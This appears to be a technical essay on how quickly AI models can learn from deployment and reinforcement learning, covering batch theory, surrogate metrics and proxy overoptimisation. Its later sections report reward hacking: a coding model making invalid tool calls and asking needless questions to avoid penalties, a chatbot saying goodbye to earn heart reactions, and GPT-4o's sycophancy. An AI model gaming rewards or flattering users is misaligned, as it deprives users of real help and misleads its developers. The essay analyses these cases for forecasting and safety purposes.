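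More efficient rollouts also helped. Engineering work raised CaPtain's throughput by a factor of 1.6, and the agent in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* cut one model's step time from 958 seconds to 180, a factor of 5.3. Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, thinks such gains could be large enough to answer the question in his title, because simple bugs waste so much computing power. This is plausible, but he has no measurements, and the published gains look small compared with the increase in task length. Going from 10,000 tokens per rollout to a million multiplies the computation by about 100.

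A stronger starting model makes every rollout more informative. At a 1% success rate, a pass-or-fail reward carries 0.08 bits on average, and 85% of groups of 16 contain no successes. At 50%, the reward carries one bit, and almost every group contains both passes and failures. The starting point also mattered when Beam's developers trained for better conversation. They rewrote the model's example reasoning to be more concise and less formulaic, which left its initial score unchanged, but the rewritten version improved much faster with the same RL recipe. That experiment used short conversations, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

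Better credit assignment (working out which decisions led to success) probably isn't essential. Beam's main run used a GRPO-style method with rewards for whole rollouts, and its scores rose without levelling off. Its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 35% to 41% in the last fifth of the run, after the developers added harder tasks. Reflection later used a much denser signal to merge two specialist models into one. The merged model attempted tasks and learned from the specialists' probabilities for every token. This transfers skills efficiently, but a specialist has to learn them first.

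The evidence on transfer from short tasks is mixed. For about a quarter of the run, Beam practised only maths, science and competitive programming, and its software-engineering scores stayed flat. But its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had practised any browsing, though some of that gain may have come from long software tasks rather than short tasks. R1-Zero is clearer evidence for starting with short attempts. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt after 8,200 updates, and the model's performance jumped immediately.

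Goedecke adds that long tasks may require persistence more than intelligence. He cites an experiment in which models failed at long puzzles because they refused to carry out hundreds of steps, though they could have written code to do them. If a model already has the skills, a little training could teach it to keep going.

Stronger starting models and gradual lengthening probably explain most of the puzzle, since both keep the success rate near the point where rewards are most informative, but none of these runs separates the causes. An estimate should therefore not reduce the gain per loop in proportion to task length.

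### The outer loop

All of these steps take place inside environments that someone has already built. When a model fails at something the environments don't cover, a person or an AI has to notice, build new tasks and train again. This outer loop is much slower than a training step.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guesses that engineers need a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments. Money is less of a constraint, because a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, and a developer may already spend $10 to $1,000 on computing power to train on a single hard task. A supply chain of companies already builds environments for the office-skills training that Patel observed.

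Training usually takes longer than building the environments. Garg and Li, whose company trains specialised models for businesses, say that the big labs' RL runs last several weeks, while their own take days. Suppose it takes a week to notice a failure, four days to build the environments and a week to test and release the result. If training takes four weeks, the outer loop lasts 46 days and can run about eight times a year. If training takes three days, the loop lasts 21 days and can run about 17 times a year.

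If the fix has to wait for an entirely new model, even fewer outer loops fit in a year. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. A nine-month run would allow little more than one outer loop a year. Developers can avoid this wait by adding RL to an existing model, so the shorter cycle-time estimates are more relevant to most failures.

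AI is already shortening the building stage. In 2025, Redwood Research thought AI systems would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own, and that this was unlikely to change very soon. By late 2026, Reflection was using agents to turn changes in software repositories into training tasks and write the tests, and other agents to look for ways to cheat. Reflection's final pool held nearly a million tasks, though it bought some from vendors and had people review the work. Frontis-MA1's developers generated most of their 5,758 environments with automated pipelines.

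Developers can also change the environments without stopping training. Reflection changed Beam's mix of tasks five times in four weeks, an average of less than five days per phase, and updated its rules against cheating as the model found new methods. For conversation, it collected new human ratings every two weeks, which would allow 26 corrections a year.

Automation can't help fix a failure until someone notices it. An AI company that uses its own model for research may notice a mistake the same day. In the yearly sales campaign, the failure shows up only in annual revenue, so the outer loop takes more than a year even if agents build the new environment overnight.

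## How far parallel copies make up for few rounds of feedback

A developer can run the sales campaign at ten thousand firms in the same year, but it cannot make the annual revenue figures arrive any sooner. Whether the extra data makes up for the wait depends on how much more data each round must bring in to save one round. That amount ranges from modest to more than anyone could collect, depending mostly on whether the model can practise its later decisions before it gets the earlier ones right.

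### One choice, one reward

Parallel copies best make up for few rounds of feedback in the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and gets a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. Suppose a company plans to send a billion emails and has written two versions. Its regret is the number of sales it loses compared with sending the better version every time. In the batched form, the company must send a whole batch before seeing any of its results.

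*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) analyses a simple strategy for choosing between two versions. The company sends each version to half of the first batch, then checks whether one did better by more than luck could plausibly explain. If so, it sends only that version from then on. Otherwise, it splits the next batch too. If there is still no clear winner before the last batch, it sends that whole batch the version with the higher average so far.

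With well-chosen batch sizes, the worst-case regret over T trials and M batches grows roughly as

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

With one batch, regret is proportional to T, because the results come too late to use. With two batches the exponent of T falls to 2/3, and with three to 4/7. As batches are added, it quickly approaches 1/2, the best possible exponent even for a learner that sees every result immediately. About log₂ ln T batches are enough to come close. For a billion trials that is 4.4, or five batches in practice. The table applies the paper's formulas to a billion trials, leaving out constant factors.

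| Batches | Worst-case regret over a billion trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 214,000 |
| 4 | 116,000 |
| 5 | 88,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 (every result seen at once) | 32,000 |

The figures show how regret scales, but they guarantee nothing for a problem of this size. Taken literally, the theorem's conditions for five batches hold only when T exceeds about 10^83. Simulations are better evidence for the pattern. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, five batches beat UCB2, an established algorithm that used roughly 50 batches. Perchet and colleagues also consider a medical study that checks patients six months after treatment. Their method would finish the study in a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 batches, which would take 28 years.

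Five batches are enough for the worst case, in which the difference between the two versions is large enough to matter but small enough to be hard to detect. A stricter standard requires near-optimal regret for every possible difference, including large ones that a good learner would spot quickly. Meeting it takes on the order of log T batches, or only about 21 for a billion trials. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends both results to any number of arms, and *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) traces both rates to earlier algorithms for learners that see each result immediately.

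The size of the batches matters as much as the number. In the five-batch plan, the company looks at its results after about 88,000 emails, 5.7 million, 46 million and 130 million. The last batch contains the other 870 million. If the company used five equal batches instead, it would send the worse version 100 million times before it learned anything. A developer that releases each new model to all its customers at once is closer to the equal-batch plan.

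Regret also includes the sales lost during testing, which a forecaster may not care about. If the company only wants to know which version is better, one round can be enough. Suppose one version sells to 3% of recipients and the other to 2%. If a million emails are split evenly between them, Perchet and colleagues' bound puts the chance of choosing the wrong version at 0.2% at most.

### When results arrive late but continuously

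Copies in real use rarely work in neat batches. They keep acting while earlier results are still on their way. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show that the cost of this delay depends on G, the largest number of results outstanding at any one time. In a stationary problem, where each option's average reward never changes,

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + a constant × G

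Suppose the company sends a million emails a day for 1,000 days and records each sale 90 days later. At any time it is waiting for 90 million results, so the penalty is on the order of 90 million emails, or 9% of the total. This is roughly equivalent to sending emails for the first 90 days without learning anything from them. The penalty occurs only once, so it would be about the same size if the campaign lasted ten years.

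But G is measured in actions rather than calendar time. If the company doubles the number of copies, twice as many emails go out before the first result arrives, so twice as many results are outstanding. Parallel copies give the company more to learn from after 90 days, but they also make more mistakes in the meantime.

Delay costs more if the market changes, for example because rivals respond to whatever works. Joulani and colleagues cover the extreme case, which they call adversarial, by assuming nothing about how the rewards arise. Their method runs a separate learner for each outstanding result, so each learner gets only a small part of the data. If R(n) is the regret without delay over n trials, the bound becomes

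regret with delay ≤ (1 + G) × R(n / (1 + G))

When R(n) is the square root of n, delay multiplies the bound on regret by the square root of 1 + G. In the email example, this raises the bound from about 32,000 to 300 million, or 30% of all emails. The true regret may be lower, since Joulani and colleagues did not know whether this bound was the best possible for a learner that sees only the results of its own choices. A real market presumably lies between the two cases.

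### Work that happens in stages

In most jobs, unlike in a bandit problem, what the learner does now affects what it gets to do next. In a sales campaign, the customer has to reply before there can be a meeting, and has to like the trial before anyone discusses a contract. A model that writes poor first emails gets almost no practice at negotiating, however many copies are running.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study how many rounds such problems need. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Their measure, deployment complexity, is the smallest number of successive policies that a developer must deploy to learn a near-optimal one, when each deployment collects a large batch of N attempts. They prove that some problems with H stages need on the order of

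H / log_d(NH)

deployments, where d is the dimension of the problem. In their proof, d is roughly the number of options at each stage.

The hard problems in the proof resemble a combination lock. At each stage, one option leads onward and all the others lead to a dead end, where the final reward is a coin toss and gives no information about the stages ahead. With ten options per stage, 100 million attempts are just enough to try every combination for the first eight stages. The records then show which choices led onward, so in the second deployment the model can repeat them and explore the next eight stages. Getting one stage further in each round takes ten times as many attempts, so the amount of data appears in the formula only as a logarithm.

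If H = 100, d = 10 and N = 10^8, then NH is 10^10, its base-10 logarithm is 10, and the formula gives about 10 deployments. The formula allows ten stages per round instead of eight to leave room for lucky guesses. With ten billion times as much data per deployment, the logarithm rises to 20 and the number of deployments falls to about five. If each deployment took a year, the extra data would save about five years.

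The formula gives only the order of magnitude. The exact theorem requires more than

(H − 2) / (2⌈log_d(NH)⌉)

deployments, where the brackets mean rounding up. This guarantees a minimum of five deployments in the first case and three in the second. With fewer, there is always some problem on which the learner fails to find a near-optimal policy at least 18% of the time.

There is also an upper limit on the number of deployments needed. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only H deployments, as long as some policy can reach every part of the problem. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, match that number with less data. Their method still needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² attempts in total to get within ε of the best possible reward. If the reward at each of the 100 stages is at most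 1, getting within one point of the best total takes about a trillion attempts, ignoring constant factors. In theory, then, this example needs somewhere between five and 100 deployments.

Copies also have to try different things, because copies that make identical choices all reach the same dead end. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, with no randomness, the minimum in the same example rises to about 450 deployments, however much data each deployment collects. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so their attempts vary. But a developer that trains every copy towards one preferred sales strategy loses part of the benefit of that variation.

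Perfect feedback would not remove the need for several rounds either. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) considers a learner that sees the exact reward and consequences of any choice it tries, as if it had repeated the choice infinitely often. For some problems, the number of batches must still grow with the dimension d, unless the learner makes an impractically large number of queries. The paper proves growth only on the order of log log d, which is 2.6 when d is a million, so the result has little practical importance. It does show, however, that the learner needs more batches because it doesn't yet know where to look, which more repetitions cannot fix.

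### What a pretrained model already knows

These theorems describe the worst case, in which a learner starts from scratch and its environment contains no hints. A language model's training data includes a great deal about selling, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error that insulting a customer is a bad way to start. Prior knowledge of this kind can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed on the combination lock.

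Suppose the model picks the right option at each of the 100 stages with probability p, independently of the other stages. A model that guesses at random has p = 10%. With 100 million attempts in each round, it gets about eight stages further per round, so it needs 13 rounds. At p = 50%, it gets about 27 stages further per round and needs four rounds. At p = 90%, about 2,700 of the first 100 million attempts get through all 100 stages. Once p exceeds about 83%, the developer can expect at least one complete success in the first round.

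The assumption of independence is optimistic, because copies of a model share the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. If the model is confidently wrong about a single stage, such as who controls the budget at hospitals, nearly every copy will fail there and the average value of p will be misleading.

In an estimate, H should therefore be the number of stages the model still has to discover one after another, which may be far smaller than the number of actions in the task. A year-long campaign could involve thousands of messages but only three or four points where the model doesn't know what works.

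The developer can also start copies at different stages of a task. Huang and colleagues point out that the minimum number of deployments can fall if the starting situations cover most of the problem. An established company has customers at every stage of a sale, so it could give some copies a first email to write and others a half-finished negotiation. A simulator can be more flexible, because the developer can reset it to any stage. Starting copies partway through works less well when the later stages depend on the model's own earlier choices. A copy that takes over a negotiation from a human colleague learns how to continue the human's deal, which may differ from the one it would have set up itself.

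### The critical batch size

Even a model that can already attempt every stage has to change its weights in steps. Each step moves the weights in an average direction calculated from a batch of attempts. A larger batch makes this average more accurate, which allows a longer step. Once the average is accurate enough, the main limit is that the best direction changes as the weights move, so adding more data to the same batch adds little.

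The following relation describes the trade-off:

(S / S_min − 1)(E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance, and E is the number of examples needed to reach it. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that performance with unlimited data, and E_min is the fewest examples that could reach it with unlimited steps. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. Training at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

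Suppose that training needs at least 100 steps (S_min) and at least a million examples (E_min), so the critical batch size is 10,000. With batches of 1,000, training takes 1,100 steps and 1.1 million examples. Batches of 10,000 cut this to 200 steps but use 2 million examples. Batches of 100,000 still need 110 steps and use 11 million examples. The first tenfold increase in batch size saves 900 steps and uses 900,000 more examples, while the second saves only 90 steps and uses 9 million more. Adding copies can't bring the total below 100 steps. If each step had to wait for a 91-day sales result, those 100 steps would take about 25 years.

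Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed this relation in 2018. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested how far larger batches can replace updates in language-model RL. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems until it scored about 77% on two years of AIME questions, using each batch for exactly one update. The last column of the table illustrates how long the same number of updates would take if each one had to wait 91 days.

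| Responses per update | Updates to reach the target | Total responses | Time at 91 days per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 30 years |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 15 years |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 7.5 years |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 3.7 years |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 3.0 years |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 1.5 years |

For batches of up to 8,192 responses, a batch eight times as large needs an eighth as many updates, so the total amount of data stays the same. Larger batches need 1.6 times as much data. The counts are approximate because the team tested accuracy only at intervals, and the last two rows don't yet show a minimum number of updates. The model had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many rounds it takes to learn a job from nothing.

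The favourable rate depended on taking longer steps with larger batches. Li and colleagues increased the learning rate, which controls the length of each step, in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 but kept the old learning rate, the model needed 100 updates instead of 60. In a second experiment, with a different model and training algorithm, results followed a similar pattern for batches of up to 2,048 responses but diverged at 4,096.

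Popular products collect far more data than this. Cursor's Tab model receives at least 25 million requests between checkpoints, about 3,000 times the largest batch that traded one for one. Fewer of those requests are redundant than this ratio suggests, because users' reactions are much noisier than a computer's grading of a mathematics answer, and noisier rewards raise the critical batch size. Yearly revenue is noisier still, so a sales model could probably use a great many copies.

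Averaging works only if the noise differs from one copy to the next. Ten thousand firms that run a campaign in the same year all face the same economy. If any two firms' results have a correlation of ρ, then n results are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, the results from 10,000 firms are worth about 99. The 300 years of pooled experience in Davidson's example have the same weakness, since they all come from the same four months. A developer can partly get around the problem by trying different tactics in the same year, because a recession hurts all of them and the comparison remains fair. But the comparison shows which tactic works best in a recession, and the next campaign may take place in a boom.

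### Several updates from one batch

The relation above is in training steps, and one closed loop can contain several. Each of R1-Zero's loops, for example, contained 16 updates. At eight steps per loop, the minimum of 100 steps would take 13 loops. If each loop lasts 91 days, that is a little over three years, compared with 25 years at one step per loop. A forecaster who assumes one step per loop can therefore greatly overestimate how long deployment learning has to take.

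The extra steps are less effective because they use stale data. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training a small mathematics model with eight steps per batch, using batches of 512 to 8,192 responses. As the learning rate rose tenfold, the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 responses to 2,000. At the highest rate, the model needed 2.3 times as many responses to reach 15% accuracy with batches of 4,096 as with batches of 512. But because each batch was eight times as large, it needed less than a third as many loops.

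Training can also break down, which is why developers usually clip the importance ratios. When the researchers removed the clip at the highest learning rate, training failed after 30,000 to 50,000 responses, whatever the batch size. That took 81 loops with the small batch but only seven to ten with the batch of 4,096. If the pattern held for much larger batches, a developer could ruin a model within a single loop, before any outcome from the changed model came back. Clipping helped the large batch most, and with it, training on batches of 4,096 did not fail at the original settings. A lower learning rate also delays failure, but it slows learning.

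### The millionth copy

Besides supplying more data of the same kind, extra copies might help by encountering different situations. Patel expects this benefit to shrink as copies are added. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would come across anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guesses that improvement follows a power law in the number of copies.

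Under a power law, the benefit of more copies depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to n^(−a), where n is the number of copies. If a is 0.1, going from a thousand copies to a million only halves the errors. If a is 0.5, the same increase cuts them by a factor of 32. Patel gives no exponent, and the evidence from mathematics training can't be used to estimate one, because larger batches there contain more attempts at the same kinds of problem.

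A reader commenting on Patel's essay argues that running many copies of an AI can make up for its slow learning. Even if AI needs a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, tens of thousands of copies could gather that data faster than one person could gain the necessary experience. The reader makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send copies to fight a thousand different wars. The same limit applies to some business decisions. A company can launch its first product only once, so all the copies advising it have only one result to learn from.

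Another reply to Patel is that many jobs have a long tail of situations that are individually rare but together make up much of the difficulty. Suppose a certain contract dispute arises once in 100 million sales, and each copy handles 1,000 sales a year. A thousand copies would have about a 1% chance of seeing the dispute in a given year, and would wait a century on average for the first case. A million copies would see about ten cases a year, with the first arriving after roughly five weeks on average. Extra copies therefore shorten the wait for rare events, though they cannot shorten the wait for annual revenue.

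The value of finding rare cases depends on the job. A rare drug interaction could kill someone, while a rare misunderstanding over an invoice hardly matters. After finding a case and changing the model, the developer still has to wait for the same situation to arise again, and then for the outcome, before it knows whether the new response works.

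## Using early signals in place of slow outcomes

A developer can shorten the wait for feedback by judging the model on an early signal that predicts the slow outcome. If the number of meetings a sales model books in its first week predicts revenue a year later, the developer can train on meetings and cut the feedback delay from 52 weeks to one.

The number of loops rises by less than that, because the other stages take as long as before. In the yearly sales campaign, they took three months, so a one-week signal shortens the cycle from 15 months to about 14 weeks. The developer then completes 3.7 loops a year instead of 0.8. To get close to 52, it would also have to train and release within hours.

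Each proxy loop also teaches less. Suppose the company tries many versions of its sales pitch and keeps the one that books the most meetings. If meetings and revenue are jointly normal across versions, with correlation ρ, then

expected revenue gain when choosing by meetings = ρ × expected gain when choosing by revenue

With a correlation of 0.5, a proxy loop brings half the gain of a full loop, so the proxy is worthwhile if it lets the developer run several times as many loops. But the model learns nothing about the part of revenue that meetings don't predict, such as renewals. The correlation also tends to fall as the proxy is used, because once every surviving version books many meetings, the remaining differences in revenue come mostly from other factors.

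### The surrogate index

Economists have a formal method for combining several early signals into one forecast. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start with an experiment that compares a treatment group with a control group but ends before the long-term outcome arrives. It records only early measures, called surrogates. The researchers then turn to older records, which contain the same early measures and the eventual outcome but don't show who received the treatment. From these records they estimate

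surrogate index = expected long-term outcome, given the early measures and the person's background

The difference in the average index between the two experimental groups is the forecast of the long-term effect.

In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum of the early signals. Suppose a regression on past accounts predicts $2,000 more annual revenue for each extra meeting and $5,000 more for each extra product trial. If a new sales model produces 0.3 more meetings and 0.1 more trials per customer than the old one, the index predicts 0.3 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 5,000 = $1,100 more annual revenue per customer.

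The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures. Once a researcher knows those measures and a person's background, also knowing whether that person received the treatment should not improve the forecast. A sales model would violate this if it booked meetings by promising features the product lacks. Its meeting count would look normal, but its customers would leave. The method also needs a fair comparison between the two groups, and the early measures must predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

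They tested the method on GAIN, a California programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had 4,405 participants and a control group of 1,040. Over 36 quarters (nine years), the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict this result, without using it, from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. To learn how early results relate to later ones, they used the records of 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

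| Quarters of early data | Effect predicted by the index (points) | Average effect during those quarters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points, or about 5%, of the true effect. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure, because much of the benefit faded. Waiting 18 months instead of nine years would allow up to six times as many loops. Waiting a single quarter would allow 36 times as many, but the index would have captured only about a sixth of the effect.

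The test was somewhat easier than a real forecast because the 36-quarter average includes the first six quarters. The accuracy also depended on assumptions that the researchers could check only because they had all nine years of data. At six quarters, they found no sign of an effect that bypassed the early measures, which would have violated the surrogacy assumption, but the comparability assumption failed a statistical test. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same early data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have already matched long-term results in several studies.

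An index can also guide decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares several ways of choosing whom to treat and checks them against 18 months of revenue. It reports that, after the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full period. A policy that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

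### Learning before the results are complete

A surrogate index normally uses data from a fixed early window. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Spotify that instead uses each day's evidence as it arrives. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to, so it measures success by the number of days someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A new show therefore has no complete results until 60 days after its first listeners discover it.

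The system begins with a forecast for the new show, based on older shows with full 60-day records. Those records reveal how listening on the third or tenth day relates to later listening. As people try the new show, a statistical filter updates the forecast every day and narrows its margin of error. In a test on past data, the forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones in a simulation built from real listening records for 200 shows. One algorithm learned only from whether the listener came back the next day, and it made poor recommendations throughout. Another learned only from complete 60-day results and did about as badly until day 60, when it began to improve. The algorithm that used partial results did almost as well as a hypothetical one that received all 60 days of results immediately. But when the researchers removed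 what the partial-results algorithm had learned from older shows, it did no better than the one that used only complete results.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. The control group got recommendations from a system that learned only from complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, the new method produced over 50% more days of listening per recommendation seen. Across all shows, the gain was 7%, even though people discovered slightly fewer shows.

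This is good evidence that partial results can replace most of a two-month wait. But Spotify had already waited the full 60 days for hundreds of earlier shows, and a developer entering a new line of work has no such history. The podcasts also could not adapt to Spotify's measure, whereas a model in training changes in whatever direction raises its score.

### When the proxy becomes the target

Online platforms have long judged changes by early signals, and their experience is mostly reassuring. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change that helps in a short test rarely turns out to be harmful later. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

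The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

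One reason for such reversals is that an early signal can predict an outcome without causing it. People with plenty of free time use a platform more and stay with it longer, so heavy use predicts staying, but pushing busy people to use the platform more may only annoy them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how hidden causes of this kind can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement and lowers long-term retention. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how a team might bring this about. If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, the team could send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

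RL searches for such tricks automatically. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller reward models as proxies. They used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to track how far training moved the model from its starting point. The large reward model's score at first rose with the square root of the divergence, then stalled or fell while training kept raising the proxy's score.

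More data makes a proxy harder to exploit, but only slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of pairwise comparisons behind the proxy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The reason is that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of a large random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Results from ten thousand client firms would therefore improve a sales proxy, but they would not let the developer optimise against it ten thousand times as hard.

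Recent experiments also show how long training against a fixed proxy can last before it stops helping. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker language model to grade each answer against a checklist. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the weaker judge's score had climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's had dropped below its earlier peak. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more steeply, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

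Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random part of the checklist at each step, so that no single item was always worth exploiting. The science score still fell by 16 to 18 points. The stronger judge is a language model too, so its score is only an estimate of quality. But if it were just too strict throughout, its scores would not rise and then fall.

Some proxies never work. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations while its true reward stayed near zero. The model's use of citations and legal jargon grew instead. A forecaster who counted those training steps as progress would have been wrong from the start.

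### Reward hacking with real users

A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that arose when Cursor trained Composer on real use.

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

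In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more of them. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward function.

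Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's reaction and the final reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is still harder to get away with than in a simulator, where it simply earns a higher score. Real users need working code, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a flaw.

That argument is persuasive for failures that users notice quickly, but neither case shows the reward correcting itself, because Cursor's engineers had to change the rules both times. Users could presumably see that a broken tool call had failed, but Cursor's data processing discarded the evidence. Users also can't report a fault they haven't found, such as a hidden design flaw.

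Users sometimes reward the wrong thing, too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts looked like a promising signal because when their share on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Meta's reward model had also tracked the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95.

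None of those ten versions had trained directly on hearts. When Meta gave hearts a small weight in training, Love reactions rose by 9.7% and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. Tripling the weight raised Love reactions by 28% but cut helpfulness by 16%. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the more heavily trained version began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The near-perfect correlation found before training did not prevent the model from exploiting the signal once training rewarded it.

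OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

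OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on its user forum). It has since added tests for sycophancy and agreed to block launches over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

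Real use exposed the fault within days, as one would expect from Cursor's argument. But the thumbs-up ratings were part of the cause, and further training on them could have made the model worse. The correction came from people who looked at the model's behaviour as a whole.

### How many proxy loops to count

An estimate can include fast proxy loops, but it should limit how many the model completes before the developer compares the proxy with the slow outcome. Call the longest useful sequence the safe run: the number of proxy loops after which the real outcome stops improving. Then

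loops to count per year = checks per year × the smaller of the safe run and the number of proxy loops that fit between checks

Suppose a developer updates its sales model every week, or 52 times a year, based on the meetings it books, and checks the results against annual revenue. If past experience suggests that revenue stops improving after 20 of these loops, the forecaster should count only 20. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, those 20 are worth about ten full loops based on revenue. The developer could complete only one loop a year if it waited for revenue each time.

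The pace also depends on when the developer checks annual revenue. The version released in week 20 doesn't have a full year of revenue until week 72. If the developer stops and waits for that figure, it completes 20 loops in 72 weeks, or about 14 a year. With a rolling check, it averages 20 a year. The first version's annual revenue arrives in week 53, which allows the developer to release version 21. Version 22 can follow a week later, and so on up to version 40, so the newest version is never more than 20 loops ahead of the last one checked. This works only if each version keeps serving a small group of customers for a full year. Otherwise the revenue figure reflects a mixture of versions.

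At each check, the developer should retrain the proxy as well as judge the model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences on the latest model's answers, training a new proxy and optimising against it. The gap between the proxy and the true reward narrowed, mostly in the first three rounds. The best results came from pooling the data from all rounds and restarting the model from its original weights each time. When training instead continued from a model that had already exploited its proxy, the model often failed to recover.

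With a bad check, the developer may therefore have completed fewer loops than it thought. If revenue turns out to have peaked with version 12, the developer should go back to that version, and the year's count falls from 20 loops to 12.

The table applies the rule to different cycle times. Its safe run of 200 comes from Yang and colleagues' science experiment and is only an illustration.

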